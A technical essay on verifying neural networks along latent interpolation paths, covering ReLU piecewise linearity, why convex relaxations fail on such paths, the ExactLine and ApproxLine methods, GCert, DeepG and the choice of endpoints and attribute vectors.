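# Exact and approximate neural network analysis along one-dimensional latent interpolation paths

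## Latent paths and why ordinary verifiers fail on them

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about all the outputs a trained network can produce from a given set of inputs. Most work considers small changes to a single input, such as a photograph in which every pixel value may change slightly. Here, the inputs are instead the images that a generative network produces along a straight line between two points in its internal coordinate space. Moving along such a line can turn a head from left to right or add a moustache to a face. A verifier can then try to prove that a second network, which classifies the person as bald or not, gives the same output throughout the change.

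*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) showed how to compute exactly what a common type of network does at every point of a line. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) applied the idea to image generators and gave up some exactness to handle networks of nearly 100,000 neurons. Both methods exist because standard verification tools do badly on such lines, for a geometric reason that a two-pixel example can show.

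### Piecewise-linear networks

A network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a function that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b and applies an activation function to the result. The multiply-and-add step, x ↦ Wx + b, is an affine map, and so is a convolution, the usual building block of image networks. The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps each positive number unchanged and replaces each negative one with zero. Each entry of a layer's output belongs to one neuron, which is active when its ReLU input z is positive.

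A stack of affine maps is itself affine, so without ReLU, depth would add nothing. ReLU makes the network piecewise affine, with creases where the pieces meet. Bollig's first example is a small network that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which equals the larger of x₁ and x₂. Its crease is the line x₁ = x₂, where the output switches between x₁ and x₂.

The same thing happens in a network of any size. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, every ReLU acts as either the identity or zero, so the whole network is one affine map. There are finitely many such patterns, and each holds on a region with flat sides. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that it is continuous and is affine on each of finitely many regions. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small window, is also piecewise linear, but smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid are not.

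### Latent codes and the paths between them

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short vector, the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds an image from the code. Mirman and colleagues experimented with codes of 32 or 64 entries and face images of 64 by 64 pixels. The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) also maps codes to images, so "decoder" below includes generators.

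Given two codes e₁ and e₂, the latent path between them is the set of codes

e(α) = e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁), with α from 0 to 1,

where α is the path position. The decoder turns this line into a continuous series of images. For the turning head, Mirman and colleagues encode a photograph and its mirror image, and the codes in between decode to heads at intermediate angles. Blending the two photographs pixel by pixel would give something else altogether, a double exposure with two faint faces on top of each other. That picture will come back.

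What shape does the line have once it has passed through the decoder? An affine map sends a straight segment to a straight segment and preserves proportions along it: the point a third of the way along stays a third of the way along. ReLU bends the segment wherever one of its coordinates changes sign. After one layer the path is therefore a polygonal chain, a series of segments joined end to end, and each later layer can bend it further. A decoder with a one-number code α and a two-pixel image already does this:

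x₁ = 1 − ReLU(2α − 1), x₂ = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2α).

As α goes from 0 to 0.5, the first pixel stays at 1 and the second rises from 0 to 1. After that, the second stays at 1 and the first falls to 0. The path therefore has two straight segments, which meet at (1,1) when α = 0.5. Paths through real decoders have far more segments. Mirman and colleagues observe that better generative models produce more of them, and suggest thinking of the number as a model's "generative resolution".

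### Proving a property for infinitely many images

A property consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. A network N satisfies the property if N(x) is in Y for every x in X. For a latent path, X is the path, and N is the decoder followed by an attribute detector, a classifier that scores traits such as "bald" or "young". Y might be the set of all outputs in which the score for "bald" is positive.

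Testing cannot settle this, because the path contains infinitely many codes. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, point out that no amount of testing or searching gives a guarantee over all the variations that a latent set encodes. Sotoudeh and Thakur found a case where sampling failed, in a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Along a line of head-on encounters at varying distance, a plot of sampled points had missed a band of "strong left" advice inside a stretch of "weak left".

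A verifier has to reason about the set as a whole, and it can be judged by its soundness and completeness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines both terms for a verifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". The verifier is sound if every property for which it answers "true" is true, and complete if it answers "true" for every true property. It is easy to achieve one without the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for a counterexample and answers "true" when it finds none is complete, but its "true" is unreliable because the search may have missed one. Soundness also normally refers to the network as a function on real numbers, whereas computers round. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, evaluated from left to right, gives 0. The paper shows that a verifier that is sound for the ideal network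 can still be wrong about the deployed one.

Most practical verifiers work layer by layer. They start with a set A₀ that contains X, then find a set A₁ that contains everything the first layer can produce from A₀, and so on to the output. If the last set lies inside Y, the property holds. A verifier may relax a set, which means replacing it with a larger one that is easier to store and propagate. Relaxation keeps the method sound because the computed sets still contain all the true outputs. But it can make the method incomplete, because the extra points may fall outside Y even when the true outputs do not, and the verifier then has to return "unknown".

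### Boxes, zonotopes and other convex sets

The simplest choice of set is a box, which gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound. Interval arithmetic takes a box with centre c and a vector of radii r through an affine layer x ↦ Wx + b by computing a new box with centre Wc + b and radii |W|r, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values appear because input j can deviate from its centre by up to rⱼ in either direction, and in the worst case all the deviations push an output the same way. For a ReLU layer, interval arithmetic applies ReLU to both bounds of every neuron.

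For the two-pixel decoder, α has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The weights are 2 and −2, so both ReLU inputs get centre 0 and radius 1, a range of −1 to 1. The two inputs are always exact opposites, but a box doesn't record how neurons are related. ReLU turns both ranges into 0 to 1, so the box for the image is the whole unit square, although the true images lie only on two of its edges. The related-work survey in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks interval bounds as the fastest and least precise of the common methods.

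A zonotope is the set of points formed by adding fixed vectors to a centre, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. Neurons can share coefficients, so the zonotope captures how their values vary together. Affine layers map zonotopes exactly to zonotopes, but when a ReLU's input can take both signs, the method has to enlarge the set to keep it a zonotope.

Other verifiers enclose each such ReLU between straight lines. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the standard construction for an input z between l < 0 and u > 0. The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with an adjustable slope between 0 and 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, so at z = 0 the relaxation allows any output up to 0.5, while the true output is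 0. To recover completeness, these tools add branch-and-bound. When the bounds are too loose, they choose a neuron and analyze the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 separately. α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), combines linear bounds of this type with branch-and-bound on graphics processors.

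Boxes, zonotopes and sets defined by linear constraints are all convex, which means they contain the whole line segment between any two of their points.

### What the convex hull adds

The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set containing it, so every convex relaxation of the decoder's output contains the convex hull of the images on the path. That hull includes the pixel-wise average of the first and last images, which for the turning head is the double exposure. Mirman and colleagues point out that every analysis based on convex relaxation has to take this nonsensical picture into account. If the attribute detector is wrong on it, the proof fails, even if the detector is right on every image the decoder actually produces. In *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*, Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021) give the same reason for building a separate verifier, GenProve, noting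 that the generated images lie on a highly non-convex surface.

The two-pixel decoder makes this concrete. Let the next layers compute

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ − 0.75) + ReLU(x₂ − 0.75),

and let the attribute count as present when g is positive. On the first piece of the chain x₁ = 1, so the first term alone contributes 0.25. On the second piece x₂ = 1 and the second term does. The value is therefore at least 0.25 along the entire path, and the property is true. The convex hull of the chain is the triangle with corners (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1). It contains (0.5, 0.5), the average of the two end images, and there both terms vanish and g = 0. Any method that passes the hull, or anything larger, on to these layers has to report a lower bound of 0 or less, and so it cannot prove the property.

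With a purely linear detector, replacing the chain with its hull would not have lowered the minimum score. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of points on the chain, and an affine function's value at that point is the same weighted average of its values at those chain points, so it cannot fall below its minimum on the chain. The lower minimum comes from the nonlinear layers that follow. The table compares g with the linear score x₁ + x₂ − 0.75.

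| Set of images | Range of g | Range of x₁ + x₂ − 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| The chain itself | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 1.25 |
| Its convex hull | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 1.25 |
| Its bounding box | 0 to 0.5 | −0.75 to 1.25 |

The box does worse than the hull on the linear score, because it also includes the all-dark image (0,0).

In the example, storing the constraints that tie each pixel to α and solving everything together at the end does not help. At α = 0.5 both ReLUs of the decoder have input 0, but the straight-line relaxation permits each of them to output 0.5, so the image (0.5, 0.5) is still allowed. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that this limitation is general. If a network is split into a front part and a back part at any hidden layer, no layer-by-layer convex relaxation gives better bounds than running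 the back part on the convex hull of the front part's outputs, however many neurons of a layer it treats jointly. The paper also proves that for any convex polytope of inputs and any chosen amount, there is a ReLU network whose computed bound is off by at least that amount. This result covers one-dimensional inputs because a line segment is a convex polytope.

Taking the hull over all layers at once, input and output together, gives exact bounds, but computing that hull already means solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues show that if the relaxation covers any fixed fraction of the layers below one, there is some network for which the bounds are again inexact.

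Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, study which functions can be written as *some* ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds precisely. Interval arithmetic fails even for some convex functions of one variable, while more advanced relaxations can handle a larger class of one-variable functions. These results are of limited use for certifying paths, because whoever produces the certificate must use the decoder and detector as trained and cannot pick a more convenient network for the same function.

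Cutting the path solves this problem. If the two-pixel example is cut at α = 0.5, each half leaves the decoder as a straight segment, which is already convex, so taking the hull adds no points. Even interval arithmetic then succeeds. On the first half it finds x₁ = 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, hence g ≥ 0.25, and the second half is the mirror image. (Boxes work here because both segments run parallel to an axis; the box around a slanted segment is much larger than the segment.) According to the general condition given by Mao and colleagues, the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on a part of the input set if that part remains a convex polytope after every layer. Branch-and-bound can in principle cut a path until this condition holds, so "fail" here means failing within a practical number of cuts. Branch-and-bound also has to find the cuts one neuron at a time, whereas Sotoudeh and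 Thakur's ExactLine computes all of them directly and in order along the line.

The length of the path matters too. The competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe tests ordinary verifiers on a benchmark in which a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The input has five dimensions, but each specification confines them to small ranges. Over a small range few neurons should change sign, so the set of images stays nearly flat and its hull adds little. A path from one face to another, or from a head to its mirror image, is not confined to a small range, so its images need not stay nearly flat.

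### One dimension against many

Restricting the inputs to a line also changes how hard verification is in theory. Over a many-dimensional region, finding an input for which a ReLU network violates the property is NP-hard (a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in the class NP). Proving that no such input exists is coNP-hard, the corresponding notion for ruling out solutions, though work in this field often loosely calls verification itself NP-hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the hardness holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, whatever full-dimensional polyhedron the inputs range over.

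Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, work out how the difficulty depends on the dimension. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer, one can list all the regions on which the network is affine and check each of them, in time

n^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N),

where N is the length of the problem's description in bits and poly(N) is some polynomial in it. The exponent comes from counting regions. The n neurons of the first hidden layer switch on or off along n hyperplanes, which divide d-dimensional space into at most about n^d regions; the next layer can divide each of those again, and so on through the ℓ − 1 hidden layers. On a line the hyperplanes are just points, and n points leave at most n + 1 intervals.

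A latent path counts as d = 1 even if the codes have 64 entries, because the map from α to e(α) is affine and merges into the decoder's first layer. The running time is therefore polynomial when the depth is fixed. For a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons (ℓ = 3), the leading factor in the running time is 10⁶ for a line and 10³⁰ for a five-dimensional region. A much better method is unlikely, because Froese and colleagues prove that this enumeration is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic problems.

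The fixed depth matters, because Froese and colleagues also prove that with unlimited depth the problem is NP-hard even for a single input number. Their construction packs many choices into that number. The early layers extract its digits, one per layer, and the later layers check whether the digits satisfy a logical formula. Decoders aren't trained to do this, but the result means that restricting the input to a line doesn't automatically make the problem easy, and ℓ may well be ten or more for a decoder followed by a detector. Whether the exact method is practical then depends on how many pieces the path has, which can be far below the worst case.

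Sotoudeh and Thakur describe their approach as a trade. Earlier tools accepted full-dimensional inputs but could not be both precise and fast, whereas restricting inputs to one dimension allows both. The resulting proof covers only the segment, which has no volume in a 64-dimensional latent space, so it does not apply to a code even slightly off the line.

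## Choosing the path and stating the property

Before computing a certificate, the analyst chooses two endpoints, the shape of the path between them, and a claim about the detector's outputs along that path. These choices determine most of what the certificate means.

### Endpoints

Mirman and colleagues check the 40 attributes labelled in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, along the path from a photograph to its mirror image. None of the attributes describes pose, so ideally the predictions stay the same as the head turns. Their second test uses a path between the codes of two photographs of the same celebrity with matching labels, and measures how much of the path keeps the shared attributes. A third path uses only one photograph and runs from its code o to o + 2m, where m is an attribute vector for "mustache".

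A mirror image is easy to produce, but for most changes a suitable second photograph is hard to find. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, give the example of a dog lying down, for which the tester would need pictures of the same dog standing and lying. They also warn that the images in between may change in unintended ways. A path between two orientations of a face may change the person's apparent gender, and a path from a picture to a copy rotated by 30° may pass through one rotated by 90°. *Beyond the Veil of Similarity* (2024), which uses generative models to add glasses to faces step by step, recommends inspecting each resulting series by hand and discarding any that ends in an unconvincing image.

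A verifier proves its statement about whatever images lie on the path, whether or not they show the intended change, so someone has to check a sample of them.

### Attribute vectors

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, describes the usual recipe, which goes back to Larsen and colleagues. Encode many labelled images, average the codes of those with the attribute, average the codes of those without it, and subtract:

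m = mean(codes with the attribute) − mean(codes without it).

Mirman and colleagues compute the mustache vector this way from 80,000 training images. Their step of 2m is twice the average difference between the two groups.

The trouble is that m picks up everything else that differs between the groups. White ran into this with smiles. In CelebA, men make up 35% of the smiling faces and 48% of the others. Suppose, as a simplification, that a smile always shifts a code by a vector a and that being male always shifts it by a vector g. The recipe then gives

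m = a + (0.35 − 0.48)g = a − 0.13g,

so subtracting m removes the smile and also pushes the face a little toward male. White saw exactly that in the output. The remedy was to duplicate training images until both groups had the same proportion of men, which cancels the g term.

Balancing also separates smiling from having an open mouth. In this case the correlation is physical and not an accident of sampling, with open mouths in 75% of the smiling faces and 23% of the rest. Balancing isolates the smile but takes the vector further from how people actually smile, so whether to balance depends on the claim.

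Balancing also needs a label for the unwanted trait. White's vector for removing blur brightened the images too, apparently because labellers tended to mark dark pictures as blurry. CelebA has no brightness label to balance on, so White instead blurred a set of images with a filter, encoded both versions and took the difference between the mean encodings.

Most people with mustaches are men, so an uncorrected mustache vector presumably makes a face more masculine as well. Such correlations affect how to interpret Mirman and colleagues' finding that the detector's output stays "no beard" on only about 83.5% of their mustache path. The detector may misclassify a mustache as a beard, or the decoder may have generated some beard along with the mustache, in which case the detector's changed output is correct.

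### What to claim about the path

Write aᵢ(α) for the detector's score for attribute i at path position α, where a positive score means "present". The strict property is that the answer never changes: for every α from 0 to 1, the detector answers as it does at α = 0. A weaker property is that it does so on at least a share s of the path, say 0.95. Mirman and colleagues call the share itself attribute consistency:

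Cᵢ(e₁, e₂) = Pr[sign aᵢ(α) = sign aᵢ(0)], with α uniform on [0, 1].

Because α is uniform, this probability is the total length of the intervals of α on which the answer is the same as the first one. A later section explains how to bound it.

The two-pixel decoder from the previous section illustrates the difference. The score g was 0.25 at both ends of the path and rose to 0.5 in the middle. Suppose the attribute counts as present only when g exceeds 0.35. On the first half of the path, g = 0.25 + ReLU(2α − 0.75), which passes 0.35 at α = 0.425, and by symmetry g drops back to 0.35 at α = 0.575. The attribute is therefore present only on a middle stretch of length 0.15, so the strict property is false and the attribute consistency is 0.85. Testing only the two end images would miss this violation.

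The definition compares the detector with its own answer at the start of the path. If that answer is wrong, a consistency of 1 means that the detector is wrong along the whole path. Using the photograph's label as the reference avoids this, and Mirman and colleagues do so for the mustache path. Average consistency is also ambiguous. An average of 0.95 over 40 attributes might mean that every answer differs from its reference on a twentieth of the path, or that 38 answers never change and two flip immediately after the start and stay flipped.

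The uniform distribution is a choice that gives equal weight to equal steps in the latent code. Those steps need not produce equal turns of the head, let alone match how often a camera sees each angle. If images from the middle of the two-pixel path were more common, with density 6α(1 − α), the consistency would fall from 0.85 to about 0.78 with the networks unchanged. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, make the general point that the strength of a visual trait has no objective scale. The method of Mirman and colleagues can handle other distributions along a segment, although their experiments use only the uniform one. Someone with data on real head angles could therefore use that data to set the distribution, provided they also know which angle each α produces.

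The meaning of a failure depends on which network the tester trusts. If the tester trusts the detector, the test checks whether the decoder keeps a bald person bald while turning the head. If the tester trusts the decoder, the same computation tests the detector. Mirman and colleagues add that someone who trusts neither can still check whether the two agree. A failure then shows only that at least one of them is wrong somewhere, and a success doesn't rule out that both make the same mistake.

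### Straight and spherical paths

Designers of generative models often assume that codes follow a standard normal distribution, in which the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared norm (squared length) of such a code averages d, the number of entries, and in high dimensions it is rarely far from d. With 32 entries, the typical norm is √32 ≈ 5.66, so nearly all codes lie close to a sphere of that radius.

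A straight path passes through the inside of the sphere. The midpoint of two independent codes has entries with variance 1/2, so its norm is near √16 = 4, and fewer than one code in a hundred is that short. The problem gets worse with dimension. With 64 entries, the norm drops from 8 to 5.66, and only about three codes in 10,000 are shorter than that. White calls this the "tent-pole" effect and shows a GAN whose images are poor in the middle of straight paths but good on curved ones. This matters for a certificate because the detector may fail on poor images that the decoder would rarely produce otherwise.

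A straight path between two codes loses less norm at its midpoint when the angle between them is smaller. For two codes of norm r at an angle θ, the midpoint has norm r·cos(θ/2). At 60° the norm falls from 5.66 to 4.90, and at 30° only to 5.46. The codes of a face and its mirror image are not independent, so their angle is worth measuring before rejecting a straight segment.

White's alternative is spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, a formula from computer animation:

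slerp(α) = [sin((1 − α)θ)/sin θ]·e₁ + [sin(αθ)/sin θ]·e₂.

If both codes have the same norm, so does every point between them, and the path is an arc of a circle centered at the origin. For independent codes, the arc spans roughly 90°. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) notes that the cosine between random directions concentrates near zero with a spread of about 1/√d. For codes with 32 entries, the angle is therefore typically within about 10° of 90°.

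The benefit of a constant norm is less clear for photographs. *Follow the Energy, Find the Path* (2025) encoded a dataset of real images into codes with 1,024 entries and found squared norms concentrated near 1,024, as the theory predicts. But *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) reports poor results from slerp on codes recovered from natural images. A typical norm is evidently not enough to make a code typical, since the model in the same paper failed to produce a proper image from a vector of equal entries scaled to the most likely norm.

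The other difficulty is that slerp paths are curved, while ExactLine and ApproxLine (the method of Mirman and colleagues) work on straight segments. One can replace the arc with k equal chords and certify each separately. For an arc of angle Θ on a sphere of radius r, the largest gap between arc and chords is r(1 − cos(Θ/2k)). With r = 5.66 and Θ = 90°:

| Number of chords | Largest gap to the arc | Smallest norm on the chords |
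|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.66 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 5.23 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 5.55 |
| 8 | 0.027 | 5.63 |
| 16 | 0.007 | 5.65 |

Doubling the number of chords cuts the gap to about a quarter. But a certificate for the eight chords does not cover the arc, which meets them only at their nine endpoints. Extending the certificate to the arc would require proving that the detector's score changes by at most L per unit of distance in latent space, and that the score stays above 0.027·L everywhere on the chords. For a deep decoder followed by a detector, the smallest L one can prove is likely to be large.

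It seems simpler to use the eight short chords themselves as the specification. Every point on them has a norm of at least 5.63, and there is no reason to think the exact arc represents a turning head more accurately than the chords do.

In principle, an exact method could also follow the arc directly. Wherever the network is affine, the input to each ReLU along the arc has the form A·cos φ + B·sin φ + C, where φ is the angle, and a formula gives its zeros. Yang and colleagues use this form in a much simpler setting. Their classifier is a vision-language model, which maps images and texts to vectors of length 1 and picks the label whose text vector is closest to the image's. The vectors of two prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and the same prompt with "triangular" added, span a plane. The method rotates the part of the image's vector that lies in this plane and leaves the rest unchanged.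 The difference between any two label scores then has the form above, so the method finds every angle at which the answer changes. In one example, the answer stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the arc and then becomes "samosa".

This certificate starts from the vector that the image encoder outputs, and the rotated vectors need not correspond to any picture. To allow for a mismatch between texts and images, Yang and colleagues also compute where the answer stays the same under any shift of the vector by up to δ. This requires a margin of δ times the distance between the two label vectors. The argument is the same as the one with L above, but here L is known exactly because only a linear step remains.

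They compare their arcs with ExactLine on the straight line between two images, which produces the double exposure described in the previous section, and measure how far each method's unchanged share differs from a reference. For changes of viewpoint on a dataset of cars, the straight line is off by 31.7 percentage points on average and the text-defined arc by 8.2. The reference is also an arc fitted in the same vector space, which favours their method. The comparison also concerns only the choice of path.

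### GCert: can one segment hold every image of a change?

So far, we can only check by inspection that a segment represents the intended change. Yuan and colleagues try to formalize this connection with their framework GCert. They want the segment from a code z to z + δ·s, where s is a direction of length 1 and δ is the maximum strength, to contain all images of a given "mutation" (such as closing the eyes) up to that strength, and no others. They impose two conditions on the generator G.

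- **Independence:** moving along s changes only the intended trait.
- **Continuity:** for some constant C and all codes z and z′, (1/C)·‖z − z′‖ ≤ dist(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C·‖z − z′‖, where dist measures the difference in meaning between two images.

To find directions, they compute the Jacobian J at z, which records how much each pixel changes with each entry of the code. A small step Δz changes the image by about JΔz. They split JᵀJ into a low-rank matrix plus noise and take the singular vectors of the low-rank part, which are mutually perpendicular. Steps along the first few vectors change the image, and steps along the others barely change it. For a local change such as closing the eyes, they compute separate Jacobians for the eye region and the rest of the image, then project an eye-changing vector onto the directions that leave the rest unchanged.

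For continuity they retrain the generator with an extra penalty. At each training step they draw two random codes z₀ and z₁ and a point z_λ a fraction λ of the way between them, and penalize

‖G(z_λ) − (1 − λ)G(z₀) − λG(z₁)‖.

The penalty therefore pulls each intermediate image toward the pixel-wise blend of the end images, the same double exposure as before. If the penalty were zero everywhere, G would be affine and every path would be a cross-fade. The ordinary training objective pulls the other way, so the result is a compromise. A small penalty on random samples also guarantees nothing about the codes between them. Even a zero penalty does not imply the lower bound, because a generator that always outputs the same image has zero penalty and violates that bound. Every piecewise-linear decoder already satisfies the upper bound in pixel distance for some C, because it has finitely many affine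 pieces and one of them must be the steepest.

Yuan and colleagues then argue that the segment contains every image of the mutation and no others. If it missed one, two different codes would have to produce the same image, which would violate the lower bound. If it contained any other image, the generator would have to jump there, which would violate the upper bound.

Neither step is valid. A missing image might come from a code off the segment, or from no code at all, and in neither case do two codes share an image. A generator's output can also move to a foreign image and back without jumping. For example, a generator that outputs its two-number code unchanged satisfies continuity with C = 1. If the mutation rotates the point (1, 0) around the origin to (0, 1), the correct set is a quarter circle. The segment between the two points shares only its ends with that set, so it misses every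 intermediate rotation, and its other points are all foreign. Independence does rule out this example, because the segment changes the distance from the origin as well as the angle, but the argument then depends on independence, which has to be assumed.

If we grant it, we can repair the argument for a special case. Suppose that the trait is a single number such as an angle, that nothing else changes along the segment, and that the continuity condition holds with dist as the difference in that number. The angle then varies without jumps and never takes the same value twice, so it must either always rise or always fall, passing through every value between the ends exactly once. A segment from 0° to 30° therefore cannot contain a 90° image. But the segment contains only one image per angle, whereas *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024)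 points out that infinitely many images fit the same short description, with small differences in, say, sunlight or the texture of a runway. "All images of the mutation" can therefore only mean the images that this generator makes from this code in this direction.

The repaired assumptions are hard to establish for a trained generator. The Jacobian describes small steps near z, so a direction that changes only the hair there may change other things farther out. Perpendicular directions in latent space also don't necessarily match separate human concepts. For local changes, GCert relies on directions that leave the image unchanged. These directions contradict the lower bound as stated, because moving along them changes the code without changing the image. Requiring the bound only along s would fix that. Yuan and colleagues sampled points on segments for rotation, translation, scaling and shearing,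 and none overshot the intended range, which is reassuring for those four changes.

*GSmooth* (2022) also uses a network to imitate a change that has no formula, but it extends the certificate to the original change only when the imitation error is small enough. GCert has no such error term, but its certificate for the segment itself still holds because its validity depends only on the verifier. GCert's directions require neither a second photograph nor labelled images, though the tester still has to look at the images and name each direction.

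### Changes that have a formula

Rotating, scaling or shearing a flat picture needs no generator, because an explicit formula with one parameter gives each transformed image. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) uses these formulas in its system DeepG. The value of a pixel in the rotated picture comes from rotating its position back by the angle φ and blending the four original pixels around that point. The result contains sines, cosines and products of them, so it is not piecewise linear in φ and ExactLine cannot partition the path.

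DeepG instead encloses each pixel value between two straight lines in φ. To get the lower line, it samples some angles, fits a line below the sampled values, bounds how far the true curve could dip below that line between samples, and lowers the line by that much. For one pixel of a handwritten digit rotated by 0° to 45°, the fitted line is 1.07 − 0.90φ (φ in radians) and the lowered line is 0.97 − 0.90φ. DeepG then passes the bounds to an ordinary verifier.

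*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) introduces Super-DeepG, which replaces DeepG's slow iterative steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. On digits rotated by up to 30° either way, with the range cut into 1° intervals, Super-DeepG certifies 98% of the images, the same as DeepG. It takes 0.40 seconds per image instead of 211, though DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. The short intervals help because pixel values change almost linearly with the angle over one degree.

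These enclosures contain some images that are not rotations, but they include every image the formula defines, and their correctness does not depend on a generator. GCert gives narrower pixel ranges than DeepG for rotated digits, but GCert's ranges enclose the generator's versions of the rotated digits, which may differ from the real ones. When a head turns to show its other cheek, no formula applied to the flat photograph can supply that side of the face, so a learned decoder has to generate details that the photograph does not contain.

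## Computing the exact partition of a line

ExactLine takes a piecewise-linear network f and a segment from Q to R in its input space, and cuts the segment into pieces on which f is affine. For a latent path, Q and R are the two latent codes, and f is the decoder followed by the attribute detector.

### What the method returns

Sotoudeh and Thakur define a linear partitioning of f on the segment QR as a list of points (P₁, …, Pₙ) with three properties:

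- P₁ = Q and Pₙ = R.
- The segments P₁P₂, P₂P₃ and so on cover QR and overlap only at their ends.
- On each segment PₖPₖ₊₁, f agrees with some affine map.

The points between Q and R are the breakpoints. An affine map preserves ratios along a line, so the output at a fraction t of the way from Pₖ to Pₖ₊₁ is (1 − t)·f(Pₖ) + t·f(Pₖ₊₁). The points and their outputs therefore determine f on the whole segment, and there is no need to store the affine maps.

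The definition allows superfluous points, since cutting an affine piece in two gives another valid list. The shortest list is unique, and *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) counts its pieces to measure how much of a network's capacity to bend a line is in use. To get the shortest list, delete any breakpoint whose output equals the value interpolated from its two neighbours. (The ExactLine appendix words this test loosely. It deletes a breakpoint that lies on the segment between its neighbours, and taken literally every breakpoint does.)

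### Affine and ReLU layers

An affine layer sends a segment to a segment, so it adds no breakpoints.

For a ReLU layer, follow one coordinate along the segment. Coordinate i has the value Qᵢ + α(Rᵢ − Qᵢ), a straight-line function of α, so it changes sign at most once, at

α = −Qᵢ / (Rᵢ − Qᵢ).

The algorithm computes this number for every coordinate, keeps those between 0 and 1, and sorts them. Between two neighbouring values no coordinate changes sign, so the layer is linear there. A coordinate with Rᵢ = Qᵢ is constant and adds nothing. (Qᵢ here is a coordinate of the point Q, whereas Pₖ is a whole point. A conference reviewer of Sotoudeh and Thakur's paper complained about the clash.)

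### Several layers

After the first ReLU layer, the path is a polygonal chain, and each of its segments becomes an input segment for the next layer. Breakpoints found in that layer are points in the space of hidden activations, so the algorithm must map them back to the original path. Each hidden segment comes from a piece of the original path on which the earlier layers act as a single affine map. A point a fraction t along the hidden segment therefore comes from the point a fraction t along that piece. If the piece runs from path position α to β, the new breakpoint is at α + t(β − α).

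The simplest program keeps each path position together with its current activation vector:

```
chain ← [(0, Q), (1, R)]
for each layer L, in order:
    if L is a ReLU layer:
        for each pair of neighbours (α, v), (β, w) in chain:
            for each coordinate i where v_i and w_i have opposite signs:
                t ← −v_i / (w_i − v_i)
                add the point (α + t(β − α), v + t(w − v))
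        sort chain by path position and drop duplicates
    replace each (α, v) in chain by (α, L(v))
return chain
```

This computation is exact and never replaces a set with a larger one. The proof shows that after every layer, all the layers so far act as one affine map between any two neighbouring points in the chain. This holds at the start, when there are no layers, and an affine layer preserves it because a composition of affine maps is affine. At a ReLU layer, the program first adds a point at every sign change, so that the ReLU is linear within each new piece, and then applies the layer to the ends of each piece.

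In a ReLU network, each neuron stays active or inactive throughout a piece, so the network's gradient is constant there, even in directions that leave the line. This is more than the definition requires. Sotoudeh and Thakur use the constant gradient to compute the output of one method of explaining predictions exactly, rather than approximately.

The same reviewer suspected that someone had already used such a simple procedure and saw no substantial theoretical contribution in it. The simplicity helps anyone who has to judge a certificate, because the method fits in a dozen lines, each easy to check.

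A ReLU layer can map a whole piece to a single point, for example when all its neurons are inactive there. The formula in the paper's composition theorem then divides zero by zero, because its denominator is the distance between the images of the piece's two ends. The theorem assumes that Q and R have different images, but a piece between them can still collapse to a point. The proof handles such pieces separately and leaves them uncut, which is correct because a constant remains constant in all later layers. The program above avoids the problem because it divides by wᵢ − vᵢ only when the two values have opposite signs.

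### The loan example

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the method with a toy network. Its inputs are a person's age x₀ and yearly income x₁ in thousands of dollars, and its outputs are a loan-approval score z₁ and a premium z₂:

z₁ = ReLU(−1.7x₀ + x₁ + 3), z₂ = ReLU(2x₀ − 1.3x₁ + 3).

Someone aged 20 who earns $30,000 expects their income to rise steadily to $50,000 by age 30. The network's outputs along the segment from Q = (20, 30) to R = (30, 50) show how it will treat this person over the ten years.

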